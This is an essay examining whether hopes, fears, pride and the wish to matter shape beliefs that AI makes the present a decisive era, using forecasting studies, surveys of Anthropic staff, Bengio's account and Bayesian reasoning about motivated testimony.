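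But the same assumption can justify a delay. Sixty million is 0.75% of the 8 billion people alive, so a one-year delay would save more of them than would die because of the delay if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. To choose between the policies, we would have to know how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it.

If people cared only about their own survival, their age would affect whether they wanted to delay AI. An American man of 75 has roughly a 4% chance of dying within a year, and a man of 25 about 0.2%. Suppose both expect AI to cure ageing and think a year's delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The younger man should want the delay and the older man should oppose it. A survey could test whether older AI researchers are more opposed to delay than younger ones who agree with them about the risk.

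### Amodei and the prophets

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that he usually said little about AI's benefits, partly because he disliked hearing AI leaders talk as if their mission was to create the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it was dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, or to see practical goals in religious terms.

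In the same essay, Amodei thought AI might be more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields as early as 2026. But he argued against an instant singularity, since running experiments and building factories take time, and he said all his predictions could easily be wrong. Continuations' *Machina Deus* nevertheless finds a deep religious longing beneath the essay's numbers and footnotes.

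Amodei's later writing is often dramatic. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow, talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two Hobbits try to rouse to defend his forest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". These images come more from adventure stories than from scripture, but they still suggest a heroic role for whoever gets humanity through this period.

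Amodei also gives his own company an important part. He says he helped found Anthropic on the theory that it could make AI safer by setting an example that competitors would feel pressure to follow. He thinks this works best if Anthropic leads, and he admits that leading also speeds up the field. The theory may be right, but it is convenient for a chief executive, because it makes his company's winning part of the best way to protect humanity.

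His recent proposals fit the warning better, because a man who thought he alone could lead people to safety would presumably want fewer people able to stop him. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and asked for coordination between companies and governments. In November he outlined a law that would require audits and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Lotz (2026) also reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

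Critics doubt that Amodei gave up much by taking these steps. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks he puts his commercial ambitions first, because he wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also argued in September that outside monitors need government power behind them, and the law Amodei proposed in November would partly provide it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the essay but wanted a pause. Forecasters at Lifland's organisation estimated that the training delay, which was at least six weeks, would hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

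Another complaint is that Amodei is confident people will come through but asserts this more than he argues for it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Someone discussing Amodei's January essay joked that his strategy resembled the last-minute escapes of Buffy the Vampire Slayer. Adventure stories usually end well, so a writer who thinks in their terms could easily come to expect a rescue.

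Overall, Amodei has followed his own warning better in what he proposes than in how he writes. He asks others to restrain his company, and he doesn't claim to know how things will end. But he has kept building the technology, and his company still has a leading part in the story he tells.

### Money, rivals, curiosity and hiring

Most of these people could have acted as they did without any of the four motives. Andreessen's firm profits when technology companies grow, and it was still promoting his manifesto in January 2026. Aschenbrenner mentions that his large bet on the chipmaker Nvidia had gone well, and Lawfare reports that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that effective altruism and e/acc are both just a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's "same old impulses".

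Money is harder to separate from the need to matter than this suggests. Another billion dollars won't change how a billionaire lives, but it may bring him respect. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that creators of technology keep only about 2% of its value, while the rest goes to society. An investor who accepts this can see every dollar he earns as a sign that he has given other people about fifty.

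Competition can also keep people building AI, regardless of how they feel about history. Musk was racing Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Amodei says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone who expects a competitor to build it anyway may see little point in stopping, even if they would prefer nobody built it.

Others are probably just curious. A researcher who has spent ten years asking whether a machine can reason will want to find out, as an astronomer wants to know what is inside a black hole. The astronomer works hard even though the answer won't change the future, so hard work on AI doesn't show that a researcher needs to believe they live in a decisive age.

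A grand purpose also helps companies hire people. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, so that those companies will copy the practice.

This is one reason public rhetoric is weak evidence of private motive. An executive might write about dragons and treacherous journeys out of a longing to be a hero, or only to recruit engineers who have that longing. If the engineers join, we learn something about them but very little about the executive. Readers also bring their own opinions to the rhetoric. Karpf points out that people who already trust Amodei will see responsible leadership in his September essay, while people who think he is a huckster will see more salesmanship.

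Private records would be better evidence, especially letters or diaries from before the writer had investors to please. Kelly needed Festinger's own papers to discover how misleading *When Prophecy Fails* was. Sacrifices such as Coxon's resignation are weaker evidence of where a belief came from.

### The same decade with different endings

Accelerationists and AI risk workers disagree about what people should do, but their stories have a good deal in common.

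| View | Why the present matters | How the story ends | Who the heroes are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-optimism | Society must choose growth over stagnation | It doesn't end, and growth continues for ever | Anyone who builds technology |
| Effective accelerationism | Intelligence is ready to spread beyond biology | A singularity, perhaps without humans | People who help the universe along |
| AGI realism | Superintelligence will settle who holds power | Humans hand over control, safely or otherwise | A few hundred insiders |
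| AI risk | People could soon lose control of AI | Extinction, unless people prevent it | People who slow AI down or make it safe |

Accelerationists see an engineer who trains a larger model as a hero, while many AI risk workers see the same engineer as a danger. Each group also gives the other an adversary. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the ideas he is fighting, and people who fear extinction can see his manifesto as an example of the complacency they have to overcome.

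The hopeful endings should appeal more to people who fear death, particularly if they expect AI to cure ageing in time. The need to matter doesn't favour either side, because a person can feel just as important speeding up the most powerful technology in history as slowing it down. If significance quest theory is right, friends and colleagues should influence which side a person takes. A young programmer in San Francisco who wants to matter might become an accelerationist or work on AI risk, depending on who they live with.

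## Tests in AI forecasts, and motives for disbelief

Manifestos and resignations are poor evidence of private motives, partly because people choose their words for an audience. Forecasters have an audience too, but they name dates, and two of the proposed motives would affect which dates they name. Hoping that AI will save them from dying would lead forecasters to name dates within their lifetimes, and wanting their work on AI to matter would lead them to name dates before they retire.

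### Just before the forecaster dies

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, once gathered public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She found that every predicted date matched the year in which the person who made the prediction would turn seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, people who look forward to a technology tend to predict it for the latest date at which they could still be alive to use it. Kurzweil's date of 2029, the year he turns 81, is an example.

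The original evidence was thin. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that nobody kept Maes's data and that Kelly heard about them from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Kelly's own small search showed only that many people expected AI within their lifetimes, which an honest forecaster in good health might also expect.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on a larger scale. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an early AI risk organisation, had collected predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI as capable as a person. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, for instance by taking the middle of a range. For 55 of them, the forecaster's lifespan could be estimated. Only 12 of these dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so Armstrong and Sotala rejected the law.

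The 22% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many dates would land there by chance. A 55-year-old man who predicts AI "in 25 years" because it sounds reasonable will have picked the year he turns 80, even if he never thought about death. A reader of Armstrong's blog post on the data, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), raised this problem and suggested pairing the ages and dates at random to see what result chance alone would give.

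Sotala did a simpler check in the discussion below the post. He assumed that every forecaster would live to 80 and found that, of 65 predictions, 31 put AI before the forecaster's expected death and 34 put it after. This tests the wish more directly, because someone who wants to live to see AI would be just as satisfied if it came forty years before their death as one year before. But the count is slightly biased against the law, because when Sotala didn't know a forecaster's age, he could include the prediction only if it was so late that the forecaster would obviously be dead.

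He also listed the gap between predicted date and expected death for 37 forecasters, counting each person once. Grouping his figures by decade gives this pattern:

| When the forecaster expected AI | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| More than 20 years before their expected death | 6 |
| 11 to 20 years before | 3 |
| 1 to 10 years before | 7 |
| In the same year | 2 |
| 1 to 10 years after | 5 |
| 11 to 20 years after | 4 |
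| More than 20 years after | 10 |

Slightly more of the predicted dates fall in the forecasters' last ten years of life, but with so few people this could easily be chance. The five forecasters who expected to miss AI by less than a decade are stronger evidence. Three of them expected to miss it by only two or three years. Nobody could have checked such a small difference, so they could have moved the date if they had badly wanted to live to see AI.

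If everyone predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own life, a 70-year-old would expect it in about ten years and a 30-year-old in about fifty. But in a later version of the same data, AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted wait.

These results count against a strong effect of the fear of death on forecasts of human-level AI. They don't rule out a weak effect, or one that occurs only in some people. Any distortion should show up mainly among older people, because a 70-year-old who honestly expects AI in 25 years has a reason to shorten the forecast and a 30-year-old doesn't. The sample is too small to look at older people separately. AI Impacts also notes that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, whereas copying one's mind into a computer might. Maes could therefore have been right about the predictions she collected.

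### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Fifteen had failed by 2012, and the waits they forecast were much like those in the other predictions.

They suggested that a date about twenty years off lets a forecaster claim to be working on something important without any risk of being proved wrong before retirement. Valentine took more of a risk by naming 2028 as the year to check his own prediction. Wanting to protect one's reputation in this way is different from wanting to matter. A researcher who mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment would choose a date just after retirement, while one who wanted to take part in the great event would choose a date some years before retirement.

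Both wishes should lead people to make shorter forecasts as they age, since a 30-year-old has about 35 working years left and a 60-year-old about five. The correlation of −0.017 therefore counts against both explanations and the Maes–Garreau law. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a few people predicted AI more than a century ahead, and such outliers can hide a modest trend. But if people of every age say "twenty years", they are probably following a convention. Twenty years leaves enough time for someone to invent whatever is missing, but is soon enough to interest a reader.

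The collection may also overrepresent short forecasts. People who think AI is two centuries away have little reason to announce it, as another of Armstrong's readers pointed out, so he suggested separating volunteered predictions from survey answers.

A further finding in the paper, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data contained no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument. Five people, including Kurzweil and Brooks, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong supplied new figures for four groups:

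| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The error doesn't affect the tests of the Maes–Garreau law or the overall count of forecasts, because neither used that column. In the corrected figures, people who had staked their careers on human-level AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. The wish to matter would produce this difference, but so would the fact that people are more likely to work on a goal they think is within reach. Armstrong warned that the numbers in each group were very small.

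### Forecasters who were too slow

In 2012, the resemblance between new AI forecasts and failed ones looked like a reason to distrust the new ones. That reason looks weaker now, because a forecaster who said in 2010 that human-level AI was twenty years away was predicting it for 2030, and many well-informed people now consider that date reasonable.

In the latest scoring of AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of progress with what different groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months generally took between six and 18 months.

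Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median answer was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, apparently including one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but the score had reached 94% by September. Even *AI 2027*, whose scenario was unusually fast, estimated that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by that month, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

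Most forecasts over this period predicted AI progress later than it happened, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people expect AI soon because they would like to live at the climax of history. Company leaders were the exception, predicting progress slightly too early. They stood to gain the most money and importance from fast progress, but they also had the best view of what was coming.

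Todd explains his own mistakes without mentioning emotion. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Todd's scoring is limited as evidence about motive. Thousands of people surprised by the same burst of progress have made one shared mistake, and they could overestimate progress over the next 18 months. Todd also had a stake in the answer, since critics had accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he lists the forecasts he got wrong and says that his forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

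The results also measure how fast AI is improving, which doesn't establish that this period will shape the future more than others. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. AI could pass every mathematics test years earlier than forecast while most people's working lives continue as before. Even a technology that remakes the economy may leave later generations free to decide what to do with it, as electricity did. To show that the present is decisive, someone would have to argue that people are about to make irreversible choices. Fast progress removes the objection that powerful AI is too far away to matter, but it doesn't show that such choices are coming.

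### Staff and the public

Anthropic's staff expect much more from AI than the American public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked both groups largely the same questions. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the survey questioned 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026.

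The researchers attribute the difference to the two groups' experiences of AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Someone who has seen AI save that much time has good reason to expect further savings.

But selection would produce the same gap, since people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to Anthropic. Motive would also produce it, because staff members' shares will be worth more and their work will have mattered more if AI succeeds. The 91% and 39% figures can't separate these explanations, and all three probably contribute.

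People who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. That is mildly reassuring about the staff, because employees who were reasoning their way towards comfort might have denied that their product would put people out of work. A wish to matter, however, would give them no reason to deny it, because a technology that causes mass unemployment is important.

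Repeating the survey may also help explain the gap, because both groups answered before AI produced a burst of mathematical results in September and October. If staff expected more because they knew more, the gap should shrink as the public hears about these results and its figure rises. The gap should change less if it came mainly from who chooses to work at Anthropic, or from what they stand to gain. A repeat would be cheap, though the researchers would need to check how many people had heard the news. They could also compare engineers with staff who own similar shares but rarely see unreleased models, such as recruiters and accountants.

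### Reasons to look away

Wishes can also make people reject the idea that AI is dangerous. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* lists many such wishes. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, so it has an interest in explaining why people disagree with it.

Dread is the simplest motive for disbelief. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and the death of everyone is even harder to think about. PauseAI suggests that they reach for more comfortable explanations of the warnings, such as that AI companies are exaggerating to attract investors or that the worried people belong to a cult. Terror management theory likewise predicts that secular people will resist the idea of extinction.

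People may also be proud of human intelligence and dislike the idea that a machine could surpass it. And films have taught them to expect a rescue. Kermode thought the need for a story led people to expect an end, but someone raised on stories in which the hero wins could just as easily expect humanity to survive.

Fear of ridicule explains why a worried researcher would keep quiet, but not why anyone would stop worrying. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying that it was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". Silence can still affect what others believe, because a young researcher who never hears a senior colleague express concern may reasonably conclude that there is nothing to be concerned about. The pressure has presumably eased now that senior staff at leading companies talk openly about extinction.

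PauseAI compares people who dismiss the danger with those who were slow to leave the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. Survivors waited six minutes on average before starting to evacuate, and about a thousand people shut down their computers or finished other office tasks first. The comparison assumes that the danger is real, which is what sceptics doubt. PauseAI's list of psychological obstacles also includes the failure of every earlier prediction of the end of the world. That record is evidence, whatever weight it deserves, and a person persuaded by it needn't be in denial.

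### Bengio's change of mind

The most detailed account of motivated disbelief comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In 2019, 33 years into his research career, he read a draft of a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of losing control of AI. In a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says he understood Russell's arguments intellectually but hadn't absorbed what they meant for his own career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

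When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. But within a month or two it had impressed him so much that he began to revise his forecast. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. TIME reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust, intellectually and emotionally.

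Bengio thinks pride was a large part of the difficulty. Most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and it hurts to think that the work may lead to disaster. He wrote that he had a 20-month-old grandchild, and that on some days he wished he could brush such thoughts away. In an October 2026 open letter to other researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he wrote more bluntly that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved.

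Bengio's testimony deserves to be taken seriously because it is unflattering to him and because he knew the arguments long before he accepted them. But he is describing his earlier views after changing his mind. In the 2023 essay he also gives ordinary reasons for those views. His laboratory's systems were too incompetent to feel threatening, and he expected society to gain a great deal from AI well before it became dangerous. A researcher without any pride might have agreed with him in 2019. Bengio remembers not wanting to think about the danger, but he can't know what he would have concluded if he had thought about it.

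Bengio's story fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as reason permits. He examined ChatGPT the way people examine unwelcome evidence, by looking for faults, and changed his mind when he couldn't find enough. His story also complicates the idea that the need to matter draws people towards the climax belief. He already thought AI was important, so he could feel that his work mattered, and that feeling made the danger hard to accept. Now that he warns the world about AI, the same need would make it hard for him to decide that the danger was small. He seems aware of this, since he wrote in 2023 that biases were probably still affecting his thinking and asked people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

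### Same evidence, different stakes

Comparing believers with sceptics can't separate motive from information, because the two groups differ in both. Researchers would have to change what people want without changing what they know.

A wish to escape death would be fairly easy to study in this way. Researchers could give people in their sixties and seventies the same summary of the evidence on treatments for ageing, then ask when such a treatment will exist. Before asking, they would tell half to assume that a government will offer it to everyone, and the other half to assume that it will go only to people born after 2010. Eligibility has nothing to do with how hard the science is, so it shouldn't affect an honest forecast. If people who could receive the treatment expected it sooner, the wish would have influenced their forecasts. The difference should be smaller among younger participants,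 because they have more time to wait.

To test for effects of pride and the need to matter, the researchers could recruit engineers who build AI systems and AI risk workers who think those systems may be catastrophic. A random half of each group would first write about something outside work that makes their life worthwhile, such as a friendship or a child, while the rest would write about their journey to work. Psychologists call the first exercise self-affirmation, and here it is meant to make people less dependent on their jobs for a sense of worth. Everyone would then read one report that gives good reasons for alarm and another that gives good reasons for calm, and say how much each had changed their estimate of the risk.

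If engineers resist bad news out of pride, those who had written about a friend or a child should find the alarming report more persuasive than other engineers do. If AI risk workers resist good news because they need to matter, the same exercise should make them more open to the reassuring report. If the two professions disagree only because they know different things, the exercise should make no difference to either.

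With 175 people in each half of each profession, or 700 altogether, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations in either profession. They would first need a pilot study to check that the exercise makes people feel less dependent on their work. Otherwise a null result could mean either that the participants had no self-protective motive or that writing about a friend for ten minutes had not weakened it.

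## What a motive shows about the truth of the belief

If researchers ran the experiments suggested so far and found that many people believe they live at a decisive time partly because they want to, that would not show that the belief is false. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail, and benzene molecules really are rings.

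In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for a common version of this mistake, explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are. Lewis's invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man, and Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone again.

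Lewis also imagined doing his accounts and finding that he had a large bank balance. A critic who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sum, because studying Lewis's character would not show whether the money is there. If the sum is wrong, Lewis's wishes may help explain the mistake.

Accelerationists who say that AI risk workers just want to be heroes are making Bulver's mistake, and so are AI risk workers who say that sceptics just can't face death. Either group could be right about its opponents' motives and still be wrong about AI.

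### When a cause undermines a belief

The origin of a belief sometimes matters. The reading on a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence of the room's temperature, because it would be the same in a heatwave or a frost, though the room may happen to be at 20 degrees.

In a debunking argument, the believer is like the thermometer. The premises are that a motive caused the belief and would have caused it whatever the facts were, and the conclusion is that the believer therefore isn't justified in holding it. This is a better argument than Bulver's because it leaves open whether the belief is true.

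A belief isn't defective just because something caused it. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes his belief and is also a good reason for it. A debunker has to find a cause that isn't a good reason for the belief.

The best-known case concerns another philosopher, G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth, while Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and he was disturbed that he might have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

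White thinks Cohen should be troubled simply by the fact that other clever people disagree with him. He also warns against requiring people to prove they are reliable without using any of the reasoning in question. Nobody could do this for all their beliefs at once, so the requirement would lead to doubt about almost everything.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) agrees that the requirement is too strict but thinks disagreement is not the whole problem. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but people would still have reason to worry about their beliefs. She proposes a milder rule, that people should become less confident when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it.

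She illustrates the rule with an imaginary experiment. A woman reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, finds it overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. A researcher then writes to tell her that hidden images had made half the participants read the data in a particular way, and that the researchers can't say which half she was in. She can't reasonably reply that she must have been lucky, since pets do help. The researcher could also have been influenced by hidden images at some time, but needn't worry, having no particular reason to think so.

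By this standard, telling AI risk workers or accelerationists that they *might* believe what they do out of a need to matter gives them very little reason to change their minds. The same is true of almost any belief. They would have a much better reason if a study found that half the people in their position came to the belief that way, but nobody has done one.

The long record of people who wrongly thought they lived at the climax of history is a more serious problem for them, and it doesn't depend on any argument about AI. Someone who replies that they are lucky to live in the one period when the belief is true is making the puppy buyer's mistake. They could reasonably point to separate evidence that their judgement is good, such as Todd's finding that AI experts have recently expected too little progress. But that is evidence that they can judge the speed of AI, and much weaker evidence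 that they can judge its place in history.

Many believers have probably learned something worrying about where their belief came from, but not enough to justify giving it up. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls this a "gray case" and argues that people in this position still have a reason to investigate further.

### Being right for the wrong reason

Motivated reasoning can also be a problem for people whose beliefs are true. Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated*, describe Rae, who trusts only French mapmakers. She ignores evidence in an Italian's work, then accepts the same evidence when she finds it in a Frenchman's. Her new belief is true and rests on good evidence, but she accepted the evidence because of the author's nationality. Carter and McKenna conclude that her belief isn't justified.

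A student is in Rae's position if she accepts a sound argument about AI only because her friends admire people who accept it. She deserves less credit than someone who would have accepted the argument from a stranger. But her motive doesn't make the argument any worse, just as Rae's motive didn't weaken the evidence about the map.

Their most unsettling case is Diane, who believes in climate change because the evidence for it is good. She then reads research on motivated reasoning and learns that people are poor judges of why they believe things. She can no longer rule out that she believes in climate change because it suits her politics. On some theories of knowledge, this doubt makes her belief unjustified, even though she never reasoned badly.

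Carter and McKenna present this as a challenge and don't claim to have proved that Diane should give up her belief. If she should, anyone who has read the same research and thinks the present is an ordinary time should give up that belief too. Because the doubt applies to both beliefs, it can't help anyone decide which is right.

### Putting numbers on a motive

These arguments mostly treat a belief as either undermined or not, but a motive may have only a partial influence, which probability can represent. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes how researchers have used Bayesian methods to study why arguments such as personal attacks are weak. They measure relevance with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

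The numbers in this example are invented. Someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the present age is decisive, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then learn that a community of well-informed people says it is. Suppose the community would say so with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 9, a probability of 8/17, or about 47%.

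Now suppose that members of the community enjoy believing that they live in a decisive age. Their enjoyment would make them slightly more likely to say the age is decisive if it is, and much more likely to say so if it isn't. The table shows how this changes the result, and what happens if the listener then finds evidence from outside the community.

| What the listener learns | Probability if the age is decisive | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the age is decisive |
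|---|---|---|---|---|
| A community with no motive says it is | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% |
| A community with a motive says it is | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 18% |
| Independent evidence also points that way | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 53% |

A listener who learned about the motive late would drop from 47% to 18%. This drop only takes back most of the confidence that the community's word had added, though it could easily feel like evidence that the community is wrong. If the motive were so strong that members would be equally likely to say the same thing in any age, the ratio would be 1 and the listener would be back at 10%, because the community's word would not be evidence either way.

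A motive could lower the figure below 10% only if it made people more likely to claim they live in a decisive age when they don't than when they do. This is possible, since people in quiet times may be more bored, but nobody has shown that it happens.

The motive also does not affect the independent evidence, which multiplies the odds by 5. In this example, that is enough to make the claim slightly more likely than not.

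### When believers choose the evidence

The people who find a belief rewarding often also collect the evidence for it. Suppose a test of AI systems has a 50% chance of an alarming result if we live in a decisive age and a 10% chance if we don't. An alarming result from a single test would have a likelihood ratio of 5, like the independent evidence in the table. But suppose the community runs ten tests and tells the public only that one was alarming.

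If the age is decisive, at least one of ten tests will almost certainly be alarming, but there is a 65% chance of that even if the age isn't decisive. The announcement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and it raises the listener's probability that the age is decisive from 18% to only 25%. Yet nobody has lied, and the alarming test may have been excellent. If the listener could see all ten results and the other nine were reassuring, the full set would count against a decisive age by about 40 to 1.

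Selection affects arguments as well as tests. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper about informal reasoning in mathematics, warns that estimates can be systematically wrong when someone has chosen the arguments to mislead. People then have to consider how the arguments were chosen as well as their content. The paper adds that hearing from two competing debaters doesn't solve this. So reading one accelerationist and one AI risk worker doesn't guarantee a balanced view, since both may leave out whatever makes the present look ordinary.

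Testimony from many believers can also seem stronger than it is. If ten members of the motivated community had reached their views separately, and each one's testimony had a likelihood ratio of 2, together they would raise a listener's confidence in the belief from 10% to 99%. But if they had all read the same few essays and wanted the same thing to be true, their combined testimony would be worth little more than one person's, and the listener's confidence would rise only to about 18%.

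### How much depends on the starting figure

The 10% at the start of the example was also invented, and some philosophers think it is far too high. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, considers the claim that people alive today are among the million most influential who will ever live. If humanity spreads to other stars, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. He argues that before looking at any evidence, we should treat ourselves as a random sample of everyone who will ever live, which makes the probability one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it would be one in a hundred million.

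Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill says a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a ratio of around 3. He thinks it much more likely that people who believe they live at the hinge of history have made a mistake. He says he might be biased too, since he would like the world to do more to prevent extinction.

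Mogensen (2022) objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill's calculation assumes humanity will have an enormous future. Most people who call the present decisive think so because humanity might not survive it. Suppose the 7.7 billion people alive now have a 10% chance of being the last generation. A random member of that generation would have a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among its million most influential people. The starting probability is then at least 10% of 1 in 7,700, or 1 in 77,000. That is still small, but more than ten trillion times larger than one in a million trillion.

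The probability rises again if the question is about a whole generation instead of a million individuals. No generation comes after the last one, so a 10% chance that ours is the last means at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential generation from now on. But if the 10% estimate of extinction risk came from the motivated community, the listener has to discount that estimate too.

The starting figure also determines how much a small risk of bias matters. A very careful thinker might always recognise a decisive age and mistake an ordinary age for one only once in a thousand times. Two listeners could agree completely about her honesty, motives and skill, and still differ on whether to believe her when she says that this age is decisive. The one who started at 10% should be 99% sure she is right, but the one who started at one in a hundred million should put the chance at only about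 1 in 100,000.

### People who would rather not believe it

The same reasoning applies to people who want the present to be ordinary. Suppose a group of engineers who build AI would have a 0.9 probability of denying that the age is decisive if it were ordinary, and a 0.3 probability if it were decisive. Their denial would lower the listener's estimate that the age is decisive from 10% to about 4%.

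If sceptics are proud of their work and don't want to think it dangerous, they will be more likely to deny the danger whether or not it is real. If the probability that they deny it is 0.98 when the work is safe and 0.6 when it is dangerous, their denial lowers the listener's estimate from 10% only to about 6%, because the motive makes the denial weaker evidence. Showing that sceptics are frightened or proud can never raise the estimate above 10%, just as showing that believers enjoy their belief doesn't lower it below 10%.

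A motive can make someone's testimony stronger evidence when they say what they would rather not. In this example, the proud engineers would admit that the age was decisive with probability 0.4 if it was and 0.02 if it wasn't, so an admission is 20 times as likely if the age was decisive. Hearing one of them admit it would raise the listener's estimate that the age was decisive from 10% to 69%. Without that pride, the ratio would be 7 and the estimate would rise to 44%.

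This is a reason to take Bengio seriously when he says that the field he helped create may be dangerous, although his later warnings carry less of this extra weight now that he is known for them. An AI risk worker who publicly concludes that the danger is smaller than they thought deserves extra attention for the same reason, as does a chief executive who tells investors that the company's product will change very little.

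### What might reduce the bias

AI risk workers have proposed ways to reason better about questions like this, some of which a person can use alone. A person can "steelman" a view they reject by building the strongest case for it. They can notice when an argument makes them want to change the subject, and ask whether they stopped thinking because they had finished or because they liked the answer. They can also plan a "line of retreat" by imagining in detail how they would live if they turned out to be wrong. Someone who has already pictured a satisfying career in another field may find it easier to consider that AI is less important than they thought.

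Other proposals are for groups. Forecasters can give ranges instead of single dates. They can also report the view they reached on their own separately from the view they hold after considering other people's opinions, which makes it easier to avoid counting the same opinion many times. A community can praise people for changing their minds. People can also be polite, because someone who feels insulted will look for faults in whatever the other person says.

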